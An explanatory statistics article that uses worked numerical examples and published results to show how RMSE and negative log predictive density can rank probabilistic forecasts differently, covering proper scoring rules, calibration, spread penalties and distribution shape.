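# Why negative log predictive density and RMSE can disagree about probabilistic forecasts, and what several metrics show together

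## What do RMSE and negative log predictive density each measure?

A probabilistic forecast of a number is a probability distribution over the values it might take. Two common measures for comparing forecasters are root mean squared error (RMSE) and negative log predictive density (NLPD). RMSE measures the typical distance between the centre of the distribution and the outcome. NLPD depends on the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome. Lower values are better for both measures, but they can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders because they depend on different features of the distribution.

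### A forecast of tomorrow's temperature

Suppose a forecaster describes tomorrow's noon temperature by a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. That bell curve is the predictive distribution. Its height at a temperature y is the predictive density there,

f(y) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The curve is 0.199 high at 20 °C and only 0.027 high at 24 °C. These heights are probabilities per degree: the chance of a temperature between 19.95 and 20.05 °C is about 0.199 × 0.1, or 2%.

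A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For a normal distribution, the central 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, here from 16.1 to 23.9 °C. Coverage is the share of outcomes, over many forecasts, that fall inside their intervals. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain the temperature on only 80 of 100 days, their coverage is 80%.

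Coverage concerns one stated probability at a time, while calibration is the agreement between all the probabilities a forecaster states and the observed frequencies. In slides for the Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), the organisers ask: "When you say 80 %, are you right 80 % of the time?" Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions, which people often measure by the average width of the intervals. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness belongs to the forecasts alone. A forecaster can therefore measure sharpness as soon as the forecasts are made, but has to wait for the outcomes to assess calibration.

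A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still know little. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated each outcome by drawing a mean from a normal distribution with variance 1/3, then adding normal noise with variance 2/3. A forecaster who knows each mean can issue a normal distribution with that mean and variance 2/3. A forecaster who knows nothing about the means can only issue a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 every time. Both are calibrated in a strong sense: the outcomes that follow a given forecast have exactly the distribution it specifies. But the informed forecaster is sharper, and over 10,000 simulated cases had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.99 for the uninformed forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery hold that a forecaster should aim for the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

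### Both measures by hand

Take n forecasts with predictive means μᵢ and predictive densities fᵢ, followed by outcomes yᵢ. Then

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² ]

NLPD = −(1/n) Σ log fᵢ(yᵢ).

The logarithm is natural, and the unit of NLPD is then the nat. For a normal forecast, taking minus the log of the density formula above gives the contribution of one outcome:

−log f(y) = log σ + 0.919 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

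where 0.919 is half the logarithm of 2π. Here are four days of invented temperature forecasts.

| Day | Mean (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) | Outcome (°C) | Squared error | Density at outcome | −log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 21 | 1 | 0.176 | 1.737 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 0.242 | 1.419 |
| 3 | 22 | 2 | 19 | 9 | 0.065 | 2.737 |
| 4 | 19 | 1 | 22 | 9 | 0.004 | 5.419 |

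The squared errors average 5, so RMSE is √5, or 2.24 °C. The last column averages 2.83 nats, which is the NLPD. (Three of the four outcomes lie inside their 95% intervals, so coverage is 75%, though four days are far too few to conclude anything from that.)

The forecaster missed by one degree on both day 1 and day 2, so the squared errors are equal. The log penalty is smaller on day 2 because the forecaster gave a narrower distribution and the outcome fell within it. On days 3 and 4 the forecaster missed by three degrees. That error is unremarkable when the standard deviation is 2 °C, but when it is 1 °C the error is three standard deviations, and the penalty nearly doubles. RMSE would be the same if the forecaster had stated different standard deviations on all four days.

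### Why NLPD can be negative

Unlike a probability, a probability density can exceed 1. Suppose a forecast of a water bath's temperature is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The area under this narrow curve must equal 1, so its peak is high, at 3.99 per °C, where the negative log density is −1.38. The peak of a normal density exceeds 1 whenever the standard deviation is below 0.399 in the outcome's units.

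With continuous outcomes, NLPD can be negative, so zero is not a perfect score. Lightning UQ Box's *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, a software tutorial, states that the values of a normal predictive distribution lie between 0 and 1, with a value near 1 meaning near certainty. That is true of class probabilities in a classification problem, but densities can exceed 1. In workshop slides titled *Lessons Learned in the Challenge*, Kohonen and Suomela (2005) reported an NLPD of −0.88 for their winning entry on one regression task and −0.65 for the runner-up. Raising e to minus the NLPD gives the geometric mean density at the outcomes, which was about 2.4 for the winning entry and about 1.9 for the runner-up.

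NLPD also depends on the unit. Converting the forecasts from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides their densities by 1.8, which adds log 1.8, or 0.59 nats, to every forecaster's score and leaves the differences between forecasters unchanged.

### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule is a function that turns a predictive distribution P and an outcome y into one number, S(P, y). Suppose the outcomes really follow a distribution Q, and write S(P, Q) for the average score that P would earn in the long run. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if

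S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P is Q. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who believes Q cannot expect to do better by reporting anything else. Under a strictly proper rule, any other report has an expected cost. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way.) They trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of it to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

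Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) gives the example of squared error plus the stated variance, (y − μ)² + σ², which resembles the sum of squared bias and variance. Its expected value is the true variance plus the squared bias plus σ², so a forecaster minimises it by getting the mean right and stating σ = 0, regardless of the true variance.

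NLPD passes, and the proof is short. Let q be the true density and p the forecast density. Adding and subtracting the integral of q log q gives

E[−log p(Y)] = −∫ q(y) log p(y) dy

= −∫ q(y) log q(y) dy + ∫ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)] dy

= H(q) + D(q‖p).

The term H(q) is the Shannon entropy of the true distribution q. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the forecaster can't change it. D(q‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the forecast p, and it accounts for all of the expected score that comes from errors in the forecast.

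It remains to show that D is never negative, and is zero only for the true distribution. For any positive t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = p/q, and integrate over the region where q is positive:

−D(q‖p) = ∫ q log(p/q) dy ≤ ∫ q (p/q − 1) dy = ∫ p dy − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because p integrates to at most 1 over any region. D is zero only if p equals q wherever q is positive. In that case p already integrates to 1 over that region, so it assigns zero probability elsewhere and the forecast matches the true distribution. If the entropy is finite, expected NLPD is therefore minimized only by the true distribution, a property called strict propriety.

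Suppose the true distribution of the noon temperature is normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. Its entropy is 2.112 nats, so a forecaster who states exactly that distribution will have an average negative log predictive density of 2.112. A forecaster who states the right mean but a standard deviation of 3 °C will average log 3 + 0.919 + 4/18, or 2.240. The excess of 0.128 nats is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the stated one.

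Because entropy differs between places and seasons, an NLPD of 2.1 for one town may reflect worse forecasting than an NLPD of 2.6 for another. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters predicted exactly the same set of cases.

### Only the density at the outcome counts

NLPD depends on the forecast only through its density at the value that occurred, a property statisticians call locality. Suppose a second forecaster for day 1 of the table put half the probability in a normal curve centred on 21 °C with standard deviation 1.13 °C and the other half in a curve of the same width centred on 35 °C. The outcome was 21 °C, where the density of this forecast is 0.176, the same as for the original forecast. The two log penalties are therefore equal, even though the second forecaster gave a heatwave a probability of one half. The mean of the second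 forecast is 28 °C, so its squared error is 49, compared with 1 for the original.

Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. The statistician José-Miguel Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability in a small interval around the true value should matter when judging a scientist's final conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call that debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred distance-sensitive scores, which give some credit for probability close to the outcome. The best known is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the cumulative distribution with the outcome.

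Anyone who does want a local score has very little choice. Bernardo proved that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule is the log score up to a positive multiplier and a term that depends on the outcome alone. Waghmare and Ziegel derive this from a general characterisation of proper scores; the idea also comes through in a sketch with a Lagrange multiplier. Let the score be s(y, p(y)) for some smooth function s. Its expected value is ∫ q(y) s(y, p(y)) dy, and the forecaster minimises this subject to ∫ p(y) dy = 1. At the minimum the derivative of q(y) s(y, p(y)) with respect to p(y) must have the same value λ at every y. Propriety requires the minimum to be at p = q. Writing z for the height of the density, this means

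z · ∂s/∂z = λ.

A density can pass through any two heights at any two points, so λ must be the same for every density. Integrating gives s = λ log z plus a function of y, where λ must be negative for lower scores to be better. The added function is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Scoring forecasts by the raw density, without the logarithm and with higher scores being better, can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the outcome follows a standard normal distribution. A forecaster who honestly reports that distribution scores 0.282 on average. One who instead reports a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 1 when the outcome falls in that range, which happens 38% of the time, and 0 otherwise, for a higher average of 0.383. Under the log score, the uniform forecast would receive an infinite penalty the first time the outcome fell outside its range.

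The uniqueness result is limited to continuous outcomes and to rules that use only the height of the density at the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, one probability fixes the other, so every score is trivially local. Waghmare and Ziegel describe other rules, such as the Hyvärinen score, that also use the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome.

### Is squared error a proper score?

Squared error takes a single number and an outcome, so to score a distribution with it one must first choose a number to stand for the distribution. The natural choice is the mean. Let the truth Q have mean μ_Q and variance σ_Q², and let the forecast P have mean μ_P. Lindgren expands the square, and the cross term vanishes:

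E[(Y − μ_P)²] = σ_Q² + (μ_Q − μ_P)².

This is smallest when μ_P = μ_Q, so the true distribution does at least as well as any other and the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same expected score as the true one. In the temperature example above, the forecasters who stated 2 °C and 3 °C both have an expected squared error of 4, as would one who stated 50 °C.

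Lindgren also demonstrates the difference with fitted models, using simulated data whose variance changes with the predictor. Lindgren fitted one model that allows for this and a second that assumes constant variance to 20 observations, then tested both on 2,000 new ones. Their mean squared errors were 6.99 and 7.39, so their RMSEs were 2.64 and 2.72, a gap of 3%. Lindgren reports a score related to the log score that can be converted to NLPD for normal forecasts, which gives 1.67 and 3.33 nats. The constant-variance model's mean was nearly as good, but its standard deviations were badly off, and squared error doesn't take them into account.

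Even so, people sometimes say that RMSE is "not proper", while Lindgren writes that mean squared error is a proper scoring rule. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Often people mean "not strictly proper", which is correct. They may also be following Gneiting (2010), who distinguishes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* between a scoring function, which takes a point forecast, and a scoring rule, which takes a whole distribution. In that usage, squared error by itself is a scoring function, so the term "proper" does not yet apply to it. Squared error is consistent for the mean, meaning that a forecaster minimises its expected value by reporting the mean. Gneiting shows that any consistent scoring function becomes a proper scoring rule when it is applied to the matching summary of the forecast distribution, which for squared error is the mean.

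Lerch and colleagues state that squared error is a proper scoring rule provided the point forecast is the predictive mean. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and median 0.69. If an evaluator applies squared error to the median, a forecaster with exactly the right distribution has an expected score of 1.09, while one who wrongly states a symmetric distribution centred on 1 scores better, at 1.00. Squared error is therefore improper when applied to the predictive median.

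Taking the square root never changes how forecasts rank on a given set of outcomes, but it can change which forecast has the lowest expected score, because the expected value of a root is not generally the root of the expected value. With a single outcome, for example, RMSE is the absolute error, and the median minimises its expected value, whereas the mean minimises expected squared error. This discrepancy shrinks as outcomes accumulate and does not arise for symmetric distributions.

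### Where the name comes from

Good proposed the log score in 1952, long before it was called NLPD. It has since been called the "ignorance score" in meteorology, "predictive deviance" in some statistical work and "negative log-likelihood" in much of machine learning. The term NLPD was used at the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, a competition run by the European research network PASCAL, with a workshop in Southampton in April 2005. Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*, explain that the organisers wanted to test whether learning algorithms could give good probabilistic predictions, so they judged entries by losses for the whole distribution as well as traditional losses for point predictions. Kohonen and Suomela, who competed, define NLPD in their workshop slides as the loss that corresponds to the logarithmic score.

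The name NLPD became especially common among users of Gaussian processes, regression models that usually output a normal distribution for each new case. The documentation for GPyTorch, a software library for these models, calls NLPD the most standard probabilistic metric for evaluating them.

### Five example forecasters

We can compare the measures exactly using five invented forecasters. Suppose each outcome is the sum of three independent parts: A, which all five know in advance; B, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.44; and C, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and which nobody can predict. Four of the forecasters know A and B and issue normal distributions centred on A + B. Their errors equal C, so each has a long-run RMSE of 1, and they differ only in the standard deviation they state. The fifth knows only A, so its errors equal B + C and its long-run RMSE is √1.44,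 or 1.2.

| Forecaster | RMSE | Stated standard deviation | Stated spread compared with actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | Exactly right |
| Wide | 1 | 1.414 | Too large: twice the true variance |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.755 | Too small by about a quarter |
| Overconfident | 1 | 0.5 | Too small by half |
| Less accurate | 1.2 | 1.2 | Exactly right |

The value 0.755 gives the narrow forecaster the same expected NLPD as the wide one. The less accurate forecaster is calibrated, like the ideal one, but less sharp.

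## Why can the two metrics rank the same forecasts in opposite orders?

RMSE and NLPD rank two of the example forecasters in opposite orders. The overconfident forecaster has a lower RMSE than the less accurate one (1 versus 1.2) but a higher NLPD (2.226 versus 1.601 nats). Its predictions are closer to the outcomes, but its predicted standard deviation is only half that of its errors, and NLPD depends on both the errors and the predicted standard deviation.

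When normal forecasts have a constant spread, NLPD is exactly the sum of a term for accuracy and a term for spread, so one can calculate when NLPD and RMSE will rank forecasts in opposite orders. The rankings can also reverse when uncertainty changes from case to case or when outcomes are not normally distributed.

### Splitting NLPD into accuracy and spread

Take a forecaster who states the same standard deviation σ every time. Averaging the normal log penalty over all outcomes turns the squared error into the mean squared error (MSE):

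NLPD = ½ log(2π) + log σ + MSE/(2σ²).

A smaller σ lowers the second term but raises the third. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) gives a multivariate version of this trade-off, in which shrinking a stated covariance that is already too small for the errors makes the expected score worse.

The log-variance and squared-error terms do not separate accuracy from spread, although people sometimes read them that way. The log-variance term does not depend on the errors, and a forecaster can make the squared-error term arbitrarily small by stating an enormous σ. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) nevertheless describes the log-variance term as the penalty for the model's error and the squared-error term as the penalty for bad calibration.

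The variance ratio r = MSE/σ² gives a cleaner split. Substituting σ² = MSE/r,

NLPD = ½ log(2π) + ½ log MSE − ½ log r + ½ r

= ½ log(2πe·MSE) + ½(r − 1 − log r).

The second line adds and subtracts ½, which is half the log of e. For normal forecasts with a constant spread, the formula is exact on any set of outcomes, even if the errors are not normal.

The first term depends only on accuracy, and doubling the RMSE adds log 2, or 0.693 nats. The second term penalizes the wrong spread. Its derivative with respect to r is ½(1 − 1/r), which is negative below r = 1 and positive above it, so the penalty has its minimum of zero at r = 1 and is positive everywhere else. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) also proves, by a different derivation, that the constant variance with the lowest NLPD is the mean squared error. The accuracy term is therefore the lowest NLPD a forecaster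 could get by keeping its predictive means and using normal distributions with one constant variance.

The spread penalty is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a normal distribution whose variance is the MSE to one with the same centre and the stated variance. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the divergence in this form.

The long-run values for the five example forecasters are:

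| Forecaster | RMSE | Accuracy term | r | Spread penalty | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1.419 | 1 | 0 | 1.419 |
| Wide | 1 | 1.419 | 0.5 | 0.097 | 1.516 |
| Narrow | 1 | 1.419 | 1.757 | 0.097 | 1.516 |
| Overconfident | 1 | 1.419 | 4 | 0.807 | 2.226 |
| Less accurate | 1.2 | 1.601 | 1 | 0 | 1.601 |

The narrow row uses a standard deviation of 0.7545, rounded to 0.755 earlier. The wide and narrow forecasters tie because they err on opposite sides of r = 1 and receive the same penalty.

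### When does the less accurate forecaster win?

Let forecaster A have the lower RMSE, and write g for the spread penalty. Subtracting one NLPD from the other shows that forecaster B wins on NLPD when

log(RMSE_B / RMSE_A) < g_A − g_B.

In the main example, the log of 1.2 is 0.182 and the difference between the penalties is 0.807, so the less accurate forecaster has the better negative log predictive density by 0.625 nats. A calibrated forecaster would still score better on this metric than the overconfident one if its RMSE were up to e^0.807, or about 2.24, times as large.

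When both forecasters miss by the same amount, the overconfident one receives the lower log penalty if the miss is smaller than 0.73, and just over half of its errors are that small. Its penalty rises steeply for larger misses, reaching 18.2 nats for a miss of 3, compared with 4.2 for the less accurate forecaster. Errors larger than 2 make up only 5% of the overconfident forecaster's cases but contribute about a quarter of its average squared-error term.

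The next table gives the penalty for other stated spreads. The last column shows how many times larger a calibrated rival's RMSE could be before the two forecasters tied on NLPD.

| Stated standard deviation ÷ RMSE | r | Spread penalty (nats) | RMSE ratio at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 6.114 | 452 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.807 | 2.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.101 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 0.012 | 1.012 |
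| 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.009 | 1.009 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.128 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.318 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.918 | 2.50 |

Small errors in the spread have little effect on NLPD. A standard deviation that is off by 10% raises it by about 0.01 nats, as much as a 1% increase in RMSE does. So if two forecasters both have roughly the right constant spread, the one with the lower RMSE will usually have the lower NLPD too, unless their RMSEs are nearly equal.

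Understating the spread costs more than overstating it by the same factor. To see that this always holds, take any r above 1 and compare it with 1/r:

g(r) − g(1/r) = ½(r − 1/r − 2 log r).

The difference is zero at r = 1, and its derivative is ½(1 − 1/r)², which is never negative. Far from r = 1 the difference is large. The penalty is 1.8 nats for a standard deviation ten times too large and 47 nats for one ten times too small. Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch*, report the same asymmetry for the covariances that navigation and tracking systems attach to their estimates. They compare absolute values of NLPD because they wrongly assume it cannot be negative, but the comparison of penalties does not depend on that assumption.

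The rankings can also reverse when the more accurate model's predictive distribution is too wide. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues showed this in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2024) by fixing a regression model's noise level far too high. Overconfidence can have a larger effect. In one nuclear-scattering comparison with only two test points, *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* reports an RMSE of 0.026 and an NLPD of 508 for one model, against 0.030 and −4.53 for another.

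A constant bias can push the variance ratio r above 1 even when the forecaster states the noise correctly. Suppose a forecaster correctly states a standard deviation of 1 but predicts 0.5 too high every time. Its mean squared error is the true variance plus the squared bias, or 1.25, so r is also 1.25. The bias adds 0.125 nats to the negative log predictive density, 0.112 in the accuracy term and 0.013 in the spread penalty. Yan and colleagues warn that the equivalent of r in their field rises both when the stated covariance is too small and when the estimates have a constant bias, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

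For normal forecasts with constant spreads, the condition can hold only if the more accurate forecaster has the larger spread penalty. That forecaster could then avoid the reversal without changing its predictive means. If the overconfident forecaster stated a standard deviation of 1, its NLPD would fall from 2.226 to 1.419 and it would beat the less accurate forecaster on both metrics.

### Uncertainty that varies from case to case

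A single spread can be right on average and wrong in every individual case. Suppose that half the outcomes have a true standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half 2. Two forecasters both predict the right mean, so they have the same RMSE,

√[(0.25 + 4)/2] = 1.458.

One of them states a standard deviation of 1.458 every time. Its variance ratio over all cases is 1, and the formula above gives an NLPD of 1.796. The other states 0.5 or 2 as appropriate. When the spread varies, NLPD for normal forecasts becomes

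NLPD = ½[log(2π) + average of log σᵢ² + average of zᵢ²],

where zᵢ is the error divided by the stated standard deviation. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) describes the average of z² as the calibration term and the average log variance as a sharpness term, which favours small stated uncertainties. With the right spreads, z² averages 1. The logs of 0.25 and 4 cancel, so the NLPD is 1.419. The two forecasters are tied on RMSE but differ by 0.377 nats on NLPD.

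The problem does not show up in the overall variance ratio because the mistakes in the two halves offset each other. For the forecaster with the constant spread, r is 0.118 on the easy cases and 1.88 on the hard ones. The penalties are 0.629 and 0.125, which average 0.377.

*Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) proves that, in a model of asset returns with changing volatility, a forecaster minimises the expected score for each case only by stating that case's true variance. If the stated variance is v and the true variance is V, the expected score is log v + V/v, up to constants. Its derivative, (v − V)/v², is negative when v < V and positive when v > V, so the only minimum is at v = V.

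If the predicted means are right, a forecaster that matches its variance to each true variance has a lower average negative log predictive density than one that uses the best constant variance. The difference is half the log of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the true variances to their geometric mean, because the best constant variance is the arithmetic mean, while the average log variance is the log of the geometric mean. Here the arithmetic mean is 2.125 and the geometric mean is 1, so the difference is 0.377.

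A gain of this size can outweigh a considerable loss of accuracy. Suppose a third forecaster's errors are 1.3 times as large on every case, and it states proportionally larger standard deviations of 0.65 and 2.6. Its RMSE is 1.895, but its NLPD of 1.681 is still better than that of the forecaster with the constant spread.

In Lindgren's simulation, the two fitted models had similar RMSEs but very different NLPDs, again because the uncertainty varied and only one of the models let its variance change.

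The two metrics can rank two forecasters in opposite orders even when both forecasters state exactly the right uncertainty on every case. Suppose calm and windy days are equally common. One forecaster has good information on calm days and poor information on windy days, so its errors have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, respectively. The other uses different sources, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.3 in all weather.

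| Forecaster | Calm days | Windy days | RMSE | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.5 | 2 | 1.458 | 1.419 |
| Steady | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.300 | 1.681 |

Large errors on windy days dominate the uneven forecaster's RMSE. On the log scale, its advantage on calm days is larger than its disadvantage on windy days, because its errors are 2.6 times smaller than the steady forecaster's on calm days but only 1.5 times larger on windy days. Both forecasters estimate their own uncertainty correctly. Which one is more useful depends on whether the harm from a 2 °C error on a windy day outweighs the benefit of extra precision on a calm day.

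The same difference arises in forecasts of many quantities at once. *Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025) evaluates temperature forecasts four weeks ahead, expressed as a combination of 500 spatial patterns. It extends the split above to many dimensions, dividing NLPD into a term for the size of the errors and a Kullback-Leibler term for the calibration of the stated covariance. The first term uses the log determinant of the error covariance, so reducing the errors by a given percentage counts equally in every pattern. Mean squared error, however, depends mostly on the few patterns with the largest variance.

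The calibration term is also harder to eliminate in this version, because it vanishes only if the stated covariance matches the actual one in overall size, in how it distributes the variance among the patterns, and in the correlations between them. Martin and colleagues found that models with many patterns scored poorly when trained only on the historical weather record. The covariance of the training errors was too small for the errors on new data, so the calibration term grew sharply.

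### The shape of the distribution

A forecast distribution can have the right mean and standard deviation in every case and still have the wrong shape. In the earlier example, waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so their standard deviation is also 1. A normal forecast with that mean and standard deviation has a variance ratio of 1 and an NLPD of 1.419, but it gives a 16% probability to waiting times below zero.

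A second forecaster states an exponential distribution with mean m. Its expected NLPD is log m + 1/m, which is 1 when m equals the true mean of 1. If it badly overestimates the mean and states m = 2, its RMSE is √2, or 1.414, while the normal forecaster's is 1. But its NLPD is 1.193, which is still 0.226 nats better than the normal forecaster's.

Heavy tails can also produce a reversal. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. If outcomes follow a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 1, a normal forecast with the correct mean and standard deviation again has an NLPD of 1.419, and its RMSE is 1.000. A forecast with the correct Laplace shape but centred 0.2 too high has a better NLPD, 1.383, but a worse RMSE, 1.020. Deshpande and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with models fitted to simulated Laplace data.

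The difference is larger when the outcome's distribution has two peaks. Suppose a bus journey takes 20 minutes on average if a level crossing is open and 30 if it is closed. The two cases are equally likely, and in each the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The mean over all journeys is 25 minutes, but only about one journey in 740 takes between 23 and 27 minutes. Three forecasters might describe the journey as follows.

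| Forecast | Mean (minutes) | RMSE | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal curve, standard deviation 5.10 | 25 | 5.10 | 3.048 |
| Two peaks, 50% each | 25 | 5.10 | 2.112 |
| Two peaks, 80% at 20 and 20% at 30 | 22 | 5.92 | 2.335 |

The first row uses the best normal curve available, but that curve peaks at 25 minutes. Its central 95% interval runs from 15 to 35 minutes, and most of that interval contains no outcomes. The forecast in the last row is wrong about how often the crossing is open, so its RMSE is higher. But it gives much more density to the times that do occur, so its negative log predictive density is 0.713 nats lower than the normal forecast's.

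Landsgesell and Knoll (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, make the same point with a die, whose mean of 3.5 is not a possible roll. They also simulated outcomes that follow one of two lines at random, so predictions of the mean often fall between the lines. They argue that benchmarks for tabular prediction that rely on RMSE and similar metrics reward a good mean and ignore the rest of the predicted distribution.

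The first two bus forecasts have the same mean and variance, so the entire gap of 0.936 nats between them comes from their shape. The Dawid-Sebastiani score, which Lindgren uses, would be the same for both because it distinguishes forecasts only through their mean and variance, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes.

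A forecast can also have a nearly perfect NLPD and a terrible RMSE. Suppose a forecaster puts 99.9% of its probability on the ideal forecaster's distribution and the other 0.1% in a narrow distribution centered 10,000 units above the ideal mean. The density at the outcomes is 0.999 times the ideal density, which raises NLPD by only 0.001 nats. But the predictive mean moves by 10 units, and RMSE rises from 1 to 10.05. Moving that 0.1% farther away increases RMSE without limit but leaves NLPD unchanged. Deshpande and colleagues cite a general result that two distributions can be close in Kullback-Leibler divergence while their means and variances are arbitrarily far apart.

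### When the metrics must agree

If all forecasts are normal and share one fixed standard deviation σ, RMSE and NLPD always give the same ranking. The log σ term is then the same for every forecast, so NLPD is a constant plus MSE/(2σ²), and the rankings agree even if σ is badly wrong. *Discovering uncertainty* (2025), which uses neural networks to model materials, notes that minimising NLPD in training is equivalent to minimising mean squared error when the variance is fixed, but not when the network also predicts the variance.

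The rankings also agree if each normal forecaster has its own constant spread but all have the same variance ratio, for example if each one's predictive standard deviation equals its own RMSE. The spread penalties are then equal, so NLPD is the log of RMSE plus a constant.

RMSE and NLPD can rank two forecasters in opposite orders even when both state the same standard deviations, if those vary from case to case. Suppose forecasters A and B both state a standard deviation of 0.5 for one outcome and 2 for another. A misses the first outcome by 1 and gets the second exactly right, while B gets the first exactly right and misses the second by 2. A has the lower mean squared error, 0.5 compared with 2, but its NLPD is 0.75 nats higher (worse) because its miss was two standard deviations and B's was one.

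NLPD and RMSE can also rank forecasts differently when the predictive distributions aren't normal. For Laplace forecasts with one shared scale, NLPD ranks by mean absolute error, which can give a different order from RMSE. For example, errors of 0, 0 and 3 have a lower mean absolute error than three errors of 1.5, but a higher RMSE.

If one forecaster knows everything that another knows, and always states the true distribution given what it knows, its expected score is at least as good under both metrics, whatever the shape or spread of the forecasts. This is because squared error of the predictive mean and the log score are both proper, so no other forecast based on the same information, including the rival's, can have a better expected score than the true distribution. The ideal forecaster has this advantage over the less accurate one because it knows both A and B, while its rival knows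 only A. The guarantee doesn't apply to the steady and uneven weather forecasters, because each has information that the other lacks.

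## Do such reversals occur with fitted models and real data?

RMSE and NLPD sometimes rank fitted models in opposite orders, and the clearest cases come from simulations. Deshpande and colleagues fitted pairs of regression models to simulated data and found that the model with the lower RMSE could have the worse test log-likelihood, which is NLPD with the sign reversed. The best evidence on how often rankings change with real data comes from *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark of 51 models on 101 regression datasets. Most of the models rank nearly the same on RMSE as on scores for the whole distribution, but a few rank very differently.

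### Two reversals in simulated data

Deshpande and colleagues drew 100 values of x between −5 and 5 and generated each outcome as sin(2x) plus normal noise with variance 0.1. They fitted two Gaussian processes with different kernels. A kernel is the function that determines how closely outcomes at different values of x should resemble each other. The first model had a periodic kernel, which suits a sine wave, but they fixed its noise variance at 1.6, which is 16 times the true value. The second had a squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth curves, and they estimated its noise variance from the data.

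On 10,000 test points, the periodic model had an RMSE of 0.355, not far above the 0.316 that the noise alone would produce. The squared-exponential model did not fit the wave and mostly predicted values near zero. Its RMSE was 0.737, yet it had a better log-likelihood than the periodic model.

The periodic model had the worse NLPD because its stated variance was at least 1.6, while its mean squared error was only 0.126. The variance ratio r was therefore at most 0.079, and the spread penalty was at least 0.81 nats. A model with the right spread could tie with it on NLPD despite an RMSE 2.25 times as large, and the squared-exponential model's RMSE was only 2.08 times as large. If the squared-exponential model's stated variance matched its errors, the formula for normal forecasts gives it an NLPD of about 1.11, against at least 1.19 for the periodic model. With a noise variance that matched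 its errors, the periodic model would have had an NLPD of about 0.38 and the better score on both metrics.

That reversal depends on a badly chosen setting. In their other example, Deshpande and colleagues estimated every free parameter by maximum likelihood from 100,000 observations, and the metrics still disagreed. The outcomes followed the line y = x, with Laplace noise of standard deviation 1. One model had the right line but assumed normal noise. The other correctly assumed Laplace noise, but its intercept was fixed at 0.45 instead of 0. These are the results on 395,000 test points.

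| Model | What it gets wrong | RMSE | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Shape of the noise | 1.000 | 1.420 |
| Laplace | Position of the line | 1.025 | 1.389 |

We can reproduce the gaps in both RMSE and NLPD almost exactly. The Laplace model's line is 0.45 too high at x = 0, and its slightly flatter slope compensates, leaving it about 0.22 too low at x = 25. The squared bias averages 0.051, and adding the noise variance of 1 gives an RMSE of √1.051, or 1.025. The lowest possible NLPD here is the entropy of the noise, 1.347 nats. Assuming normal noise raises NLPD by 0.073 nats, while the misplaced line raises it by 0.042, so the Laplace model's NLPD is lower by 0.031 nats.

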